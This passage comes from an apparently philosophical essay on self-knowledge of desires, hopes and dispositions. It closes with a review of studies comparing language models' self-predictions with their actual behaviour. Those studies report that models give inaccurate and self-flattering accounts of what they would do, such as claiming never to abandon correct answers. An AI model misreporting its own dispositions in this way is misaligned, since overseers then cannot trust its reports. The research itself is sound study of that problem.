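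This gives phenomenal simulation a clear advantage over the transparency method, because Carson's companion can think about drinking and find that she isn't drawn to it, and the man on the sofa can notice that the idea of a bicycle ride doesn't appeal to him. But neither learns from this that they lack a standing desire, since low spirits might be keeping one from showing.

Gertler's objection about finding out what one already believed applies to desires too, since the diner may have had no desire for a soufflé until she imagined one. Peterson accepts that the method can create the desire it reveals, because he thinks occurrent desires are brief events and each new episode is a new desire. This hardly matters if she is deciding what to order, but it does if she is trying to find out whether she has wanted to leave her job all year.

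### Recognising the feeling as a desire

Peterson considers the objection that Carson might know he was feeling *this* towards water without knowing that the feeling was a desire. He replies that people learn the connection early. A small child feels drawn to a bottle of milk, thinks "I want that milk", and reaches for it. After many such episodes, she recognises the attraction as the experience of wanting. Peterson concedes that the judgment "I want water" is less secure than "I am experiencing this", but thinks it is secure enough for privileged access.

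The child has learned that a kind of feeling is generally connected with a kind of behaviour. Anyone can know this, so only the first part of Carson's method may seem exclusive to him, as Peterson objected in Katherine's case.

If Peterson is right about desire, the two cases differ. Katherine has to infer a standing state from its effects, while Carson only has to classify a state he is already aware of, as he does when he calls an ache a pain. But this reply assumes that the attraction Carson feels *is* the desire. If it is only a manifestation of the desire, he needs an inference too. How secure his answer is also depends on how he classifies the feeling. Peterson thinks that a state that produced action would still be a desire if it had no feel at all, so what makes the attraction a desire is its causal role, which Carson can't discover just by attending to how it feels.

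People may also misread what attracts them. If Katherine imagines having another baby and feels strongly drawn to the idea, something other than a new child may be attracting her. Peterson mentions theories, such as Burge's, on which people can securely grasp what they are thinking about. On such a theory, Katherine may know securely that she is thinking about a baby without knowing which part of the imagined scene attracts her. She can vary the scene and try again, as Lawlor suggests, but then she is comparing her reactions and inferring what attracts her.

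Another worry is that people rarely go through five steps before asking for a glass of water. Peterson replies that privileged access may be rare for some people, but that most mature adults can use something like his method when they reflect carefully. Otherwise, people can learn what they want in more ordinary ways. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the appeal to Carson's case, which was persuasive because he seemed to know immediately what he wanted. If he skipped the careful steps, Peterson's method does not explain the knowledge the example was meant to illustrate.

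It is also unclear how Carson could tell that he had been cautious enough. Peterson answers that Carson must be cautious but need not know that he is, and that he can test himself by trying to doubt what he seems to feel. But Peterson requires a person to be aware that her judgment matches her feeling, because he thinks evidence gives her no real assurance unless she is aware that it supports her belief. An internalist who accepts this might ask for the same assurance that she has been cautious enough, since her judgment depends on her caution.

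Finally, the feeling may end or change before the person has finished examining it. Peterson considers this one of the more serious objections, but replies only that some experiences last long enough. Carson's attraction to water probably will, though a passing desire for a soufflé may not.

### What remains of standing desires

When the woman doing her tax return stops to think about her friends, phenomenal simulation can reveal only that she now feels drawn to their well-being. She still has to infer that she wanted this all afternoon.

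A strict dispositionalist might use the same inference to defend privileged access to standing desires. In his journal article, Peterson says that this defense would give up strict dispositionalism, because anyone who infers a standing desire from an occurrent one has admitted that some desires are not dispositional. He also doubts that such feelings are a reliable enough sign of a standing desire.

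The dissertation considers a similar complaint about Peterson's own solution. People usually care more about the standing desires that make them who they are than about feelings that come and go, so privileged access to the feelings might seem unimportant. Peterson replies that occurrent desires matter because they explain what people do, and because they are often signs of standing desires and may be better evidence of them than behaviour is.

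He acknowledges that the first reply is limited, because the desire someone examines may be gone by the time she acts, in which case a later desire of the same type moves her. Carson may know for certain that he feels drawn to water as he walks along the road, but he will turn on the tap because of the attraction he feels when he reaches it.

### Curiosity and hope

Peterson extends his account to curiosity. He lives next to Wrigley Field, a baseball stadium in Chicago, and when he hears the crowd roar he wonders what has happened. He thinks this curiosity has its own feel, which he calls felt intrigue. Christopher Shields compares it to a mental itch. The sound, his belief that something has gone well for the Cubs, and his interest in the team cause Peterson's curiosity. The curiosity causes a desire to find out, which may lead him to check the score.

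People are curious about questions rather than statements. For example, someone can be curious whether it will rain, but not "curious that" it will rain. A person therefore learns that he is curious by holding a question in mind and attending to whether it intrigues him. The remaining steps are the same as for desire.

Many philosophers think that curiosity is a desire to know. Dennis Whitcomb supports this view by noting that curiosity motivates people and can be satisfied, as thirst can. Peterson replies that only the resulting desire motivates, and that intrigue does not feel like attraction. He admits that it is hard to find a clear case of someone who is curious but does not want to know the answer. His argument that curiosity and the desire to know are separate states therefore rests largely on a comparison of how they feel. Even if curiosity is a desire to know, he can still say that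 people know they are curious by noticing that they feel drawn to finding out.

Hope is more complicated because it seems to have parts. Peterson (2024), in *The Self-Knowledge of Combinatory States*, starts from the standard view that hoping for something means wanting it to happen and believing that it is possible but has not happened yet. On this view, Carson hopes that a car will come if he wants one to come and believes that one might. He could learn that he has this hope by learning that he has the desire and the belief, then inferring that together they make up the hope.

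Peterson accepts that people can infer a hope from a desire and a belief they are aware of, but thinks this demands too much of most people, who have never considered what hope consists of. Perhaps they rely on a theory of hope without realising it. Peterson objects that they could then easily work out what hope is, and most people don't seem to know. This objection is doubtful, because native speakers can hear every word of a sentence and tell that it is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

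As an alternative, he adapts Byrne's transparency method. The rule is roughly that if something is possible and would be good, one should believe that one hopes for it. Carson can then discover his hope by thinking about the road. Requiring that the thing be possible excludes mere wishes. A person may think it would be good if the dead came back to life, but she does not hope for it if she thinks it is impossible.

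Peterson offers this rule on the assumption that Byrne's general approach works. If the approach doesn't work for desire, it is unlikely to work for hope. Carson's companion may agree that a car could come and that this would be good, but be too listless to hope for one.

Peterson thinks it is harder to explain how people could know a hope by introspection without first knowing its parts. An inner scanner that detected hopes but not the beliefs and desires in them would be needlessly elaborate. Introspection might succeed if some disputed claims about the felt quality of attitudes are true. In the dissertation, he considers whether a creature without sensations or feelings of attraction might still feel hope. If so, hope would have a feel of its own. But he recognises that such a creature may be inconceivable if every hope includes a desire.

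If people have to know a hope through its parts, a desire and a belief, they can have privileged access to the hope only if they have such access to both parts. Carson may be able to meet this condition while he feels drawn to the thought of a car and consciously judges that one might come. But a mother's hope that her son will one day forgive his brother may last twenty years, most of which she spends thinking about other things. Her hope consists of a standing desire and a standing belief, and on Peterson's account she has privileged access to neither.

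## Whether one can know first-personally what one would do

Carson may know for certain that he feels drawn to water, and perhaps that he hopes for a car, without knowing what he would do if a car stopped for him. Peterson's method never requires him to predict this. But people often predict their own behavior, for instance when they promise to look after a friend's dog or refuse to keep chocolate in the house. According to Gertler's premise, some of the factors that would shape how people act in a new situation probably can't be discovered by any purely first-personal method. Whether this prevents people from knowing what they would do depends partly on how they try to find out.

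### Three answers about a lost wallet

Suppose a friend asks the woman from our first example what she would do if she found a wallet with £200 in it on an empty street. "I'd hand it in," she says. She could have reached this answer in at least three ways.

A woman who wonders whether she would hand in a lost wallet might consult her record. She handed in a purse last year, and she once went back to a shop to pay for something the cashier had missed, so she infers that she would probably hand in the wallet too. In *Self-Knowing Interpreters*, Coliva counts this kind of induction as third-personal self-knowledge, along with taking a friend's word about one's own character. The woman's sister can make the same inference, and may also remember that the woman took towels from a hotel. The inference is more secure the more closely the old cases resemble the new one. The purse may be a poor guide,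 since it contained only £12 and the woman found it at work, where a colleague might have seen her keep it.

She might instead have imagined the situation. She pictures the wet pavement, opens the wallet, sees a face on a driving licence, and notices that she is already looking for an address. Only she can notice this reaction as it happens, although her sister could imagine the same scene. Her answer is secure only if she would react to a real wallet as she reacts to the imagined one.

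Or she might have considered whether it would be right to keep the money, concluded that it wouldn't, and decided to hand in any wallet she finds. Her sister can predict this decision or try to influence it, but can't make it for her. Deciding is therefore the clearest candidate for a uniquely first-personal method, if it counts at all as a way of finding out what she would do.

When the woman says "I'd hand it in," she may not know whether she is making a forecast, reporting an imagined reaction or forming a resolution, and a quick answer may combine all three.

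### Trying out a decision

In the 1980s, the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed that people often predict behaviour by simulating it, without applying a theory of how minds work. Ordinarily, a person's beliefs and desires feed into a decision-making process, which produces a decision and then an action. In a simulation, she feeds pretend beliefs and desires into the same process and uses the resulting decision as her prediction instead of acting on it. In one of Gordon's examples, he considers what he would do if he heard footsteps coming from the basement. He imagines hearing them, leaves the rest of his situation as it is, and decides what to do within the pretence.

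One can reply to Gertler by appealing to simulation. Her argument depends on assuming that a person can't learn first-personally what she would do unless she can also detect the factors that would determine it. But anyone can find out what a calculator shows for 17 × 23 by pressing the keys, without knowing anything about its circuits. Likewise, if the woman has a reckless streak she doesn't know about, it may influence her pretend decision just as it would influence a real one, so she can learn what she would do just by noticing what she decides when she pretends.

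It is less clear that the method is uniquely first-personal, because Gordon and Goldman also used simulation to explain how people understand each other. The woman's sister can pretend to have the woman's debts and dislike of filling in forms, and see what decision results. For this reason, Coliva counts imagining one's own reactions as a third-personal method.

There is still a difference between the sisters. Only the woman can use an imagined wallet to test the process that would produce her own action. Her sister uses her own decision-making as a substitute, which may give the right answer but won't be affected by the woman's recklessness.

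This is a good reason to call the woman's pretend decision exclusive to her, but she still has to move from that decision to a claim about what she would really do. On Goldman's account, she recognises the decision by introspection and then ascribes it to the person she is simulating, here herself in another situation. Gordon thinks she can do without introspection. She answers the question "What shall I do?" within the pretence, and attaches the answer to the supposition that she has found a wallet. His version resembles the transparency method, since she attends to the wallet and not to her own mind.

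Both versions assume that her pretend decision matches the one she would make on the street. She cannot check this with another simulation. Her evidence for it is how well her earlier simulations predicted what she did, and her sister may remember that too. As with Katherine, only part of the method is exclusive to the person who uses it.

### What the imagined street leaves out

The woman's pretend decision will reliably match her real one only if she imagines the situation correctly. Her recklessness may affect the pretend decision even if she doesn't know she is reckless, because it is part of how she makes decisions. But something in the street can affect it only if she imagines it, and only if imagining it influences her as the real thing would. She may leave out the rain, or the fact that the nearest police station closed in the spring. Or she may include her unpaid gas bill and still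 feel less tempted than she would with £200 in her hand.

According to *On the psychology of self-prediction*, a paper on how people take account of obstacles to what they intend to do, imagined futures tend to be idealised and oversimplified, and they leave out the many other ways events could unfold.

Simulation works best when imagining something is nearly the same as encountering it. If a friend asks the woman whether she would find a certain joke funny, she can go through it in her head and see whether she laughs. This triggers the disposition, just as, on Smithies's account, people trigger a belief by considering the question. Imagining a wallet does much less to trigger the relevant disposition, because she can't use the imagined money to pay a bill.

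Tooming and Miyazono (2023), in *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, review research finding that people generally predict correctly whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but often misjudge how strongly they will feel about it and for how long. Academics overestimate how sad they would be if they didn't get tenure, and students overestimate how much a break-up would affect them. People also underestimate some feelings, such as the pain of being ostracised.

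People make these overestimates partly because they think about the event and forget everything else that will affect their mood, and partly because they ignore how they will cope. Coping is mostly unconscious, so it is a good example of the kind of hidden factor Gertler has in mind. Imagining a rejection letter for a minute is unlikely to trigger it, so someone who simulates the bad news will notice the first shock but miss the recovery.

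Some of the apparent errors may come from how researchers ask the questions. Tooming and Miyazono cite Levine and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that when people are asked to predict how they will feel in general, they take the question to be about their feelings towards the event. After the event, researchers ask how they feel in general, so the two answers concern different things. A 2016 study by Doré and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate when both questions were about the event itself. So the woman may be quite good at predicting that she would feel ashamed of keeping the money, but worse at predicting whether the shame would still bother her a month later.

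Imagination can also reveal what a person cares about now. In *Knowing Yourself*, another chapter of his 2014 book, Cassam describes Woody, who imagines his teenage children's bedrooms and notices a mixture of dismay and irritation. He feels much the same when he remembers leaving his desk untidy. He infers from these reactions that he cares about tidiness, and from this and similar evidence that he is fastidious. His friends have to rely on what he says and does, but he can also use these feelings as evidence. Cassam still considers Woody's conclusion a fallible inference, and notes that Woody could tell his friends about the feelings.

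Woody's method works fairly well because being fastidious consists largely in being bothered by certain things, and he is bothered as soon as he thinks of them. The same is true of Nick, who can discover his superstition by imagining that he has spilt some salt. Gertler cites a 1999 paper by Oliver Schultheiss and Joachim Brunstein, who studied whether people can detect their unconscious motives by imagining. They assessed these motives from stories the participants made up about pictures, and found that people's commitment to a goal was more in line with their motives when they had first vividly imagined pursuing it. This suggests that imagining can put people in touch with a standing motive they would not otherwise report. It doesn't show that they could tell what they would do when the motive conflicted with something else.

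Tooming and Miyazono argue that some facts about what a person values depend on how she would feel later. In their continuation of Katherine's story, she concludes that she values having another child and gives birth to a daughter, but then feels disappointed and finds herself mumbling that this isn't what she wanted. They think her disappointment is a reason to believe that she never really valued having another child, or did so only superficially. A defender of Katherine could say that months of broken sleep are masking what she values. Either way, she could not have learned from her earlier daydreams how she would feel, because they did not include the broken sleep or this particular child.

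### Deciding what one would do

The woman who answers her friend by making a decision resolves to hand in any wallet she finds, rather than predicting whether she would. Her resolution is a state that will lead her to hand in a wallet if she finds one, at least when nothing interferes, so it is a disposition on our definition. She seems to know about the resolution just from having made it. A critic of Gertler could therefore claim that decisions give people first-personal knowledge of some of their dispositions.

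But her friend may have been asking about a different disposition. Before the question came up, the woman may have been inclined to pocket the money. She can correctly say what she is now resolved to do, but she has not discovered what she would have done if she had found a wallet on her way to meet her friend. Gertler makes the same complaint about people who find out whether their toes are wiggling by wiggling them.

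Decisions also cover only what people can do at will. The woman can decide to hand in the wallet, but she can't decide not to feel tempted by it, or decide to feel ashamed if she keeps it. Many dispositions are dispositions to feel something, and she can't find out about those by deciding.

Even with actions, a resolution may fail in two ways. On the street, the woman may still think she ought to hand in the wallet and intend to do so later, but put it in her bag and never hand it in. Or she may give up the resolution as soon as she sees the money, telling herself that the owner can obviously afford to lose it. The second kind of resolution is finkish, like the husband's desire to tell his wife about the debt. The woman really has resolved to hand in the wallet, even though she wouldn't do it.

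Coliva accepts that a person may have privileged access to her intention to be loyal without special authority about whether she will be loyal. Similarly, in the wallet case, even if the woman is certain of what she has decided, her knowledge of what she would do can't be more secure than the connection between her decisions and her actions. If she has kept four out of five resolutions of this kind, she could reasonably put the probability that she will keep this one at about 0.8. Her sister can treat whether she will keep it as an open question, though Moran may be right that the woman herself can't while she is making up her mind.

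Decisions are a much better guide to what a person would do when the action is easy and nothing tempts the person to do otherwise. A man who decides to order soup if the waiter has any left can be almost certain that he would order it. He is right because he knows that little in a restaurant could stop him, but he would be mistaken to think that his decision had ruled out all interference.

### Predictions that change behaviour

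A person's answer about what she would do may influence her later behaviour, even if she meant it only as a forecast. In an experiment published in 1980, Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) report in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* that 49% predicted they would. When the request came, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't.

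The size of the error depends on which counterfactual we consider. The comparison group suggests that only about 4% of these people would have agreed if nobody had asked them for a prediction, so the predictions were 45 percentage points too high by that standard. They were 18 points too high compared with what people did after making a prediction. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing", because people who make an over-optimistic prediction then go some way towards making it true. He suggested that people making a prediction imagine themselves doing the thing and connect it with reasons for doing it.

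Greenwald and colleagues tested the effect on voting. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, they telephoned 60 students who said they were registered to vote. They asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes and were then asked for their main reason. On the count most favourable to the students, 87.5% of them voted, compared with 64.3% of the other 28. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it fell just short of significance on a more cautious version of the test. A similar experiment with 62 students who had not yet registered showed no significant effect on whether they registered.

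Some of the students may have decided to vote during the telephone call, since giving a reason for voting is part of deciding to. If so, they knew their intention as well as anyone could, and had to keep to it for only a day. Even so, about one in eight did not vote.

Later research suggests that such questions usually make much less difference than in Sherman's experiment. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests with almost 55,000 participants. They estimated an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after adjusting for studies that had probably gone unpublished. Sherman's result corresponds to an effect of about 1.3. On a standard conversion, if half the people in a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 would raise that share to about 61%,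 and an effect of 0.15 would raise it to about 57%.

Questions that asked for a prediction had an average effect of 0.29, while questions about intentions had an average effect of 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero. The difference between the two was not significant, but its direction is the opposite of what one would expect if the questions worked mainly by getting people to form intentions. Wood and colleagues also found little support for the idea that the effect depends on people imagining the action. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out in a commentary with the same title that their own review had reached a different conclusion, and they judge the case for using such questions in public health to be limited.

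According to the meta-analysis, asking people to predict what they would do hardly changes their disposition in most cases. This helps anyone who uses self-prediction to discover a disposition that already exists, but it also means that most over-optimistic predictions are not self-fulfilling.

### Better at predicting other people

People typically expect to behave more generously than their peers, and they can't all be right. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) investigated whether people are too optimistic about themselves or too cynical about others. They asked students to predict their own and other students' behaviour, then checked what the students did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, summarises their results and those of several similar studies.

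| Behaviour | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up a spilt jigsaw when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping to pick it up in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

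In every case, people's predictions about others were closer to the truth. Students in the daffodil study were unreliable judges of what they themselves would do. At most 60% of them predicted their own behavior correctly, even if everyone who bought a daffodil had predicted it. Somebody who had never met the students would have been right about 57% of them by predicting that none would buy one.

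The predictions about others were only estimates of how many people would do something. A student can correctly believe that about half of her classmates will buy a daffodil without knowing whether the man next to her will. To find out who knows more about a particular person, we have to test whose predictions better distinguish the people who vote from those who don't.

Even apart from their overall optimism, people may predict their own behaviour only slightly better than outsiders do. In one of the voting studies, people's predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, compared with 0.48 for predictions by strangers who received five pieces of information about a person's attitude to the election. Squared, these correlations mean that the predictions account for about 26% and 23% of the variation in who voted. Dunning reports a similar pattern for exam results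 and intelligence tests. He also cites a 2008 study by Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl, who had people and their acquaintances rate the people's everyday behaviour and compared both sets of ratings with sound recordings of their daily lives.

People who know someone well sometimes make better predictions about her than she does. According to Dunning, roommates and parents are better than students at predicting how long the students' romances will last. Supervisors and fellow trainees are better than surgeons in training at predicting how well those surgeons will do in their final exams. These outcomes depend on more than what a person would do at will, since a romance also depends on the partner and an exam on what the examiners ask. But a student who relies on how she feels about her boyfriend tonight can easily overlook facts about the relationship that her roommate sees every week.

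Dunning's explanation is that people expect circumstances to influence others but think of their own behaviour as the result of their intentions. Students predicting their own exam results, for example, put too much weight on the mark they are aiming for, whereas they put more weight on earlier marks when predicting someone else's result. Many self-predictions are thus more like resolutions than forecasts, and they fail for the same reasons as resolutions.

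If this is right, people should predict their own behavior better when they treat themselves more as an outsider would. In *Self-Prediction*, Osberg and Shrauger (1986) found some evidence for this. Two of their four studies tested how the information people use affects their accuracy. People were more accurate when they attended to their personal base rate, meaning how often they had acted that way before, and to their personal dispositions. The woman's record gives her base rate, and her sister can consult it too.

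People do not always overrate themselves, however. Dunning describes a study in which children at a summer school in Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give away if asked. When researchers asked them to donate a week later, children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while children from countries such as Spain gave on average as many as they had predicted. Dunning attributes the difference to the greater emphasis on individual choice in some cultures. Whatever the explanation, not every method of predicting one's own behaviour leads to over-optimism. But many individual predictions could still have been wrong in the group whose average was correct, since some children may have given fewer sweets than they predicted and others more.

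The wallet case differs from the daffodils case because keeping the wallet would be wrong, whereas walking past a charity stall is not. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley's finding that people see themselves as less likely than others to behave badly, and that this difference is larger than the one for good behaviour. People also expect to feel worse than others would after doing something unethical. Part of the reason is that they judge themselves by their good intentions. The woman can therefore be sincere about her intentions and still be wrong about what she would do with the £200 if nobody were watching.

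### What the errors show about Gertler's premise

These findings count against the *security* of self-prediction. They don't by themselves rule out a uniquely first-personal method of predicting what one would do, because a method can be both exclusive and unreliable. A student who says he will buy a daffodil may be reporting a resolution that only he could have made, even if he forgets it before he reaches the stall.

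The jigsaw experiment supports Gertler's premise more directly. People are less likely to help when others are standing by, partly because each takes the others' inaction as a cue to do nothing. The actual rate of helping fell by 27 percentage points in a group. Participants expected a fall of 22 points for other people but none for themselves, so they knew about this influence but did not detect it when they considered their own case. If they had simulated the situation accurately, they would have felt less inclined to help in a group, whether or not they knew why. A factor they could not detect first-personally would have greatly affected what they did, and they could best have allowed for it by applying what they knew about people in general.

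They overestimated how often others would help, by 22 points for people alone and 27 points for people in a group. They knew roughly how much the group mattered from general knowledge, but that knowledge would not have made anyone's answer highly secure.

Gilbert Harman, whom Cassam discusses, draws a stronger conclusion from experiments like this. He thinks that situations explain people's behaviour and that there is no reason to believe in character traits as ordinarily understood. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, every participant was willing to give a stranger what seemed to be electric shocks of at least 300 volts, and 65% went up to 450. If Harman is right, there may be no trait of honesty for the woman to know about, only facts about what she would do on particular streets. Cassam replies that an extreme experiment does not show that character never matters. Woody's boss may be the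 reason he labels his files, but not the reason he also folds his clothes and complains about his children's bedrooms. Even on Cassam's view, knowing one's character is not enough to know what one would do in a situation as unusual as Milgram's.

The evidence is much weaker as support for Peterson's general claim that nobody has privileged access to any dispositional state. Most of these studies concern generosity, civic duty or achievement, where people have an obvious motive to think well of themselves. A man who says that he would drink water if he had it, or would say "Copenhagen" if asked for the capital of Denmark, has much less reason to flatter himself and far fewer influences to overlook. A poor average also doesn't show that everybody is equally poor at self-prediction. Strangers were slightly worse than people themselves at separating those who voted from those who didn't, so some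 of the errors may reflect how hard voting is for anyone to predict. But people overestimated overall turnout much more when they predicted their own behaviour than when they predicted other people's.

People may also have an advantage in knowing their dispositions when these show mainly in feelings. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire describes a model on which people know better than others how anxious or optimistic they are, while those who know them well are better judges of how funny or assertive they are. Her reason is that others have trouble judging a person's thoughts and feelings, and the person has trouble seeing her own behaviour objectively. Dunning also accepts that people have special insight into the doubts and anxieties they hide from others.

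But this kind of advantage does not amount to a uniquely first-personal method of knowing a disposition. A man who says he would be anxious before a speech probably remembers how he felt before the last three. Nobody else felt that anxiety, but he could describe it to his wife, and she could make the same prediction. As with Woody, only the evidence is private to him, not the inference from it. He may also feel anxious when he merely thinks about the speech. If so, he has triggered part of the disposition, and he can be much surer of that part than of whether he would go through with the speech.

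In the wallet case, Dunning would advise the woman to ask what other people would do in her place, or to let somebody who knows her a little make the prediction. This would probably bring her closer to the truth than consulting her intentions, but her sister could use the same method.

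## Whether language models' reports about their dispositions can be trusted

To test what the woman would do with a lost wallet, her friend would have to leave one in her path repeatedly and somehow make her forget each test before the next. Researchers can do almost the same with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, first using a huge collection of text and then usually using examples of how an assistant should behave.

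Suppose a user asks a model what it would do if a shopkeeper asked it for fake customer reviews, and the model answers, "I would refuse." This is a self-prediction about a request the model has not received. If the answer is true, and not by accident, the model has a disposition to refuse. The shopkeeper's request is the stimulus condition and the refusal is the manifestation.

Researchers can test whether a language model has the dispositions it reports without settling whether it has a mind, just as they can test whether salt dissolves. It is harder to establish whether the model *knows* what it would do, since knowledge normally requires belief. But researchers can still ask how accurate its reports are and whether it has a way of reaching them that others lack. These questions correspond to the two conditions for privileged access.

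*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests whether models can predict their own refusals, using 300 requests that range from harmless to clearly harmful on ten sensitive topics, such as fraud and weapons. The model first predicts whether it would refuse a request. The researchers then make the same request in a new conversation and classify the reply. The model has no record of its prediction in the new conversation, which prevents the effect Sherman found in people, who partly made their own predictions come true.

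A model could correctly predict its responses to some of these requests without knowing anything about itself in particular. Nearly every assistant refuses to help somebody build a bomb, so a model can predict its own refusal from how assistants usually behave. The borderline requests are probably a better test of self-knowledge, because models are more likely to differ in how they handle them.

### Reports that would fit any assistant

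In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to separate what models can report about themselves from what they can report about AI assistants in general. They studied nine models on nine tests of behaviour, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one test, a model answers an exam question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers count how often the model gives up its correct answer. Models give in more often in some subjects than in others, so a model with good self-knowledge should be able to predict which subjects.

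When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04, which makes the predictions almost useless. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When the researchers showed them the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was at least as high, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated better still with a model's behaviour, at 0.35.

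Models can report something individual about their dispositions only if they don't all behave alike. They differ little in which exam subjects are hard for them, where Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to a particular model. The figure was about 97% in tests of whether models follow a policy while carrying out a task, but the models' self-predictions were poor there too. The evidence from these tests is weaker, because the models saw only how each task began, and it is hard to forecast a long interaction from its opening.

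When the models saw the exact questions, their self-predictions slightly improved on a forecast based on the average behaviour of other models. Blandfort and Pawar warn that the improvement could come from reading the questions well, which a different model might also do.

Asking models about themselves also made their answers more flattering. On six tests where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description rated themselves 0.15 lower than AI agents in general, on a scale where 1 means "always". In the test of giving up correct answers, one Llama model predicted a rate of 0% in every subject. People also expect to behave better than others do, as the daffodil study showed, and a similar remedy helps with models. Asking a model about assistants in general removes much of the bias and predicts the model's behaviour about as well as asking about itself.

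Other comparisons of models' self-reports with their behaviour are also discouraging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a scale for guardedness, roughly how cautious a model is. Human raters could see stable differences between the models, but the correlation between their ratings and the models' self-descriptions was −0.14. Models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words either. With only 25 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looks within individual models and finds several traits for which higher self-ratings went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

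Part of the gap between the preferences models state and the choices they make may come from how researchers ask. A model asked whether it values honesty or kindness more, with no neutral option, must pick one even if it has no settled preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could give a neutral answer to such abstract questions, the preferences they did state agreed much better with their choices in concrete situations. But when they could also give neutral answers in the concrete situations, many did so almost every time, and the agreement fell to about zero or below. A single figure for the gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers the researchers allowed.

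### Predicting itself and predicting another model

Even if models usually answer from general knowledge, they might have a better way of predicting themselves that they use only after suitable training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the test that most later work uses. They trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples to predict features of its own answers, then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples about Llama. If Llama could use only what the examples taught it, GPT-4o should have learned to predict Llama about as well as Llama predicted itself.

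The questions were about simple features of short answers. In one example, a model had to give the second character of what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". In other questions, the model had to predict whether it would produce an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

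On new kinds of prompts, Llama correctly predicted its own behavior 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%), so the advantage was not just a result of one model being better overall. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%, so more training would not have closed the gap. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, was less than one percentage point better at predicting itself than another model was.

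Binder and colleagues then changed how GPT-4o behaved by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions partly followed a change that nobody had described to it, whereas the insomniacs in Storms and Nisbett's experiment did not notice how a pill had affected their sleep.

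Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behaviour by simulating itself, first working out internally what it would write and then picking out the feature it was asked about. This resembles Gordon's and Goldman's account, in which people predict behaviour by trying out a decision in imagination. Self-simulation would also explain why the predictions changed along with the behaviour, since the same process would produce both.

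The advantage disappeared on questions closer to the ones people want answered. Llama was trained to predict whether it would change its answer in response to a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. The models also did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a reply, the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be favourable. This is unsurprising if they predict by simulation, because they can't compose a whole review internally before giving the first word of an answer. The training also didn't clearly improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

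The successes may have an explanation other than introspection. A woman may predict her own choices better than a stranger does, but if her twin sister predicts them equally well, the woman's advantage over the stranger may come from habits of mind the sisters share rather than from looking inward. Binder and colleagues compared Llama with GPT-4o, which are very different models, so the comparison was closer to one with a stranger than with a twin.

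Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made the comparison using near-twins. They tested 21 models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In the first experiment, they asked each model which of two sentences was better English and compared its answer with the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. These probabilities measure how disposed a model is to produce each sentence, so the researchers could determine the disposition without waiting for the model to produce either one.

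The models' answers correlated only weakly with the models' own probabilities, never above 0.25. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a text, had the same result, even with nonsense texts that had no correct continuation.

These results are compatible with Binder and colleagues', because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before training. But they show that we can't conclude a model introspects just because it predicts itself better than a different model does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts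 it has learned, but denies that the results show any awareness of its own processing.

Two further papers find that models have an advantage in reporting on themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models can learn to explain their internal computations more accurately than other models can, even more capable ones. But models also explained each other better when they were more similar, as the twin explanation predicts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. This ability does not transfer easily between tasks, however, so success on one kind of question gives limited support to a report like "I would refuse".

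### Explaining a decision

A model's explanation of what it just did may also help people predict what it would do next. If a model says it refused to write reviews because they would deceive customers, one would expect it to agree to write an obvious advertisement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

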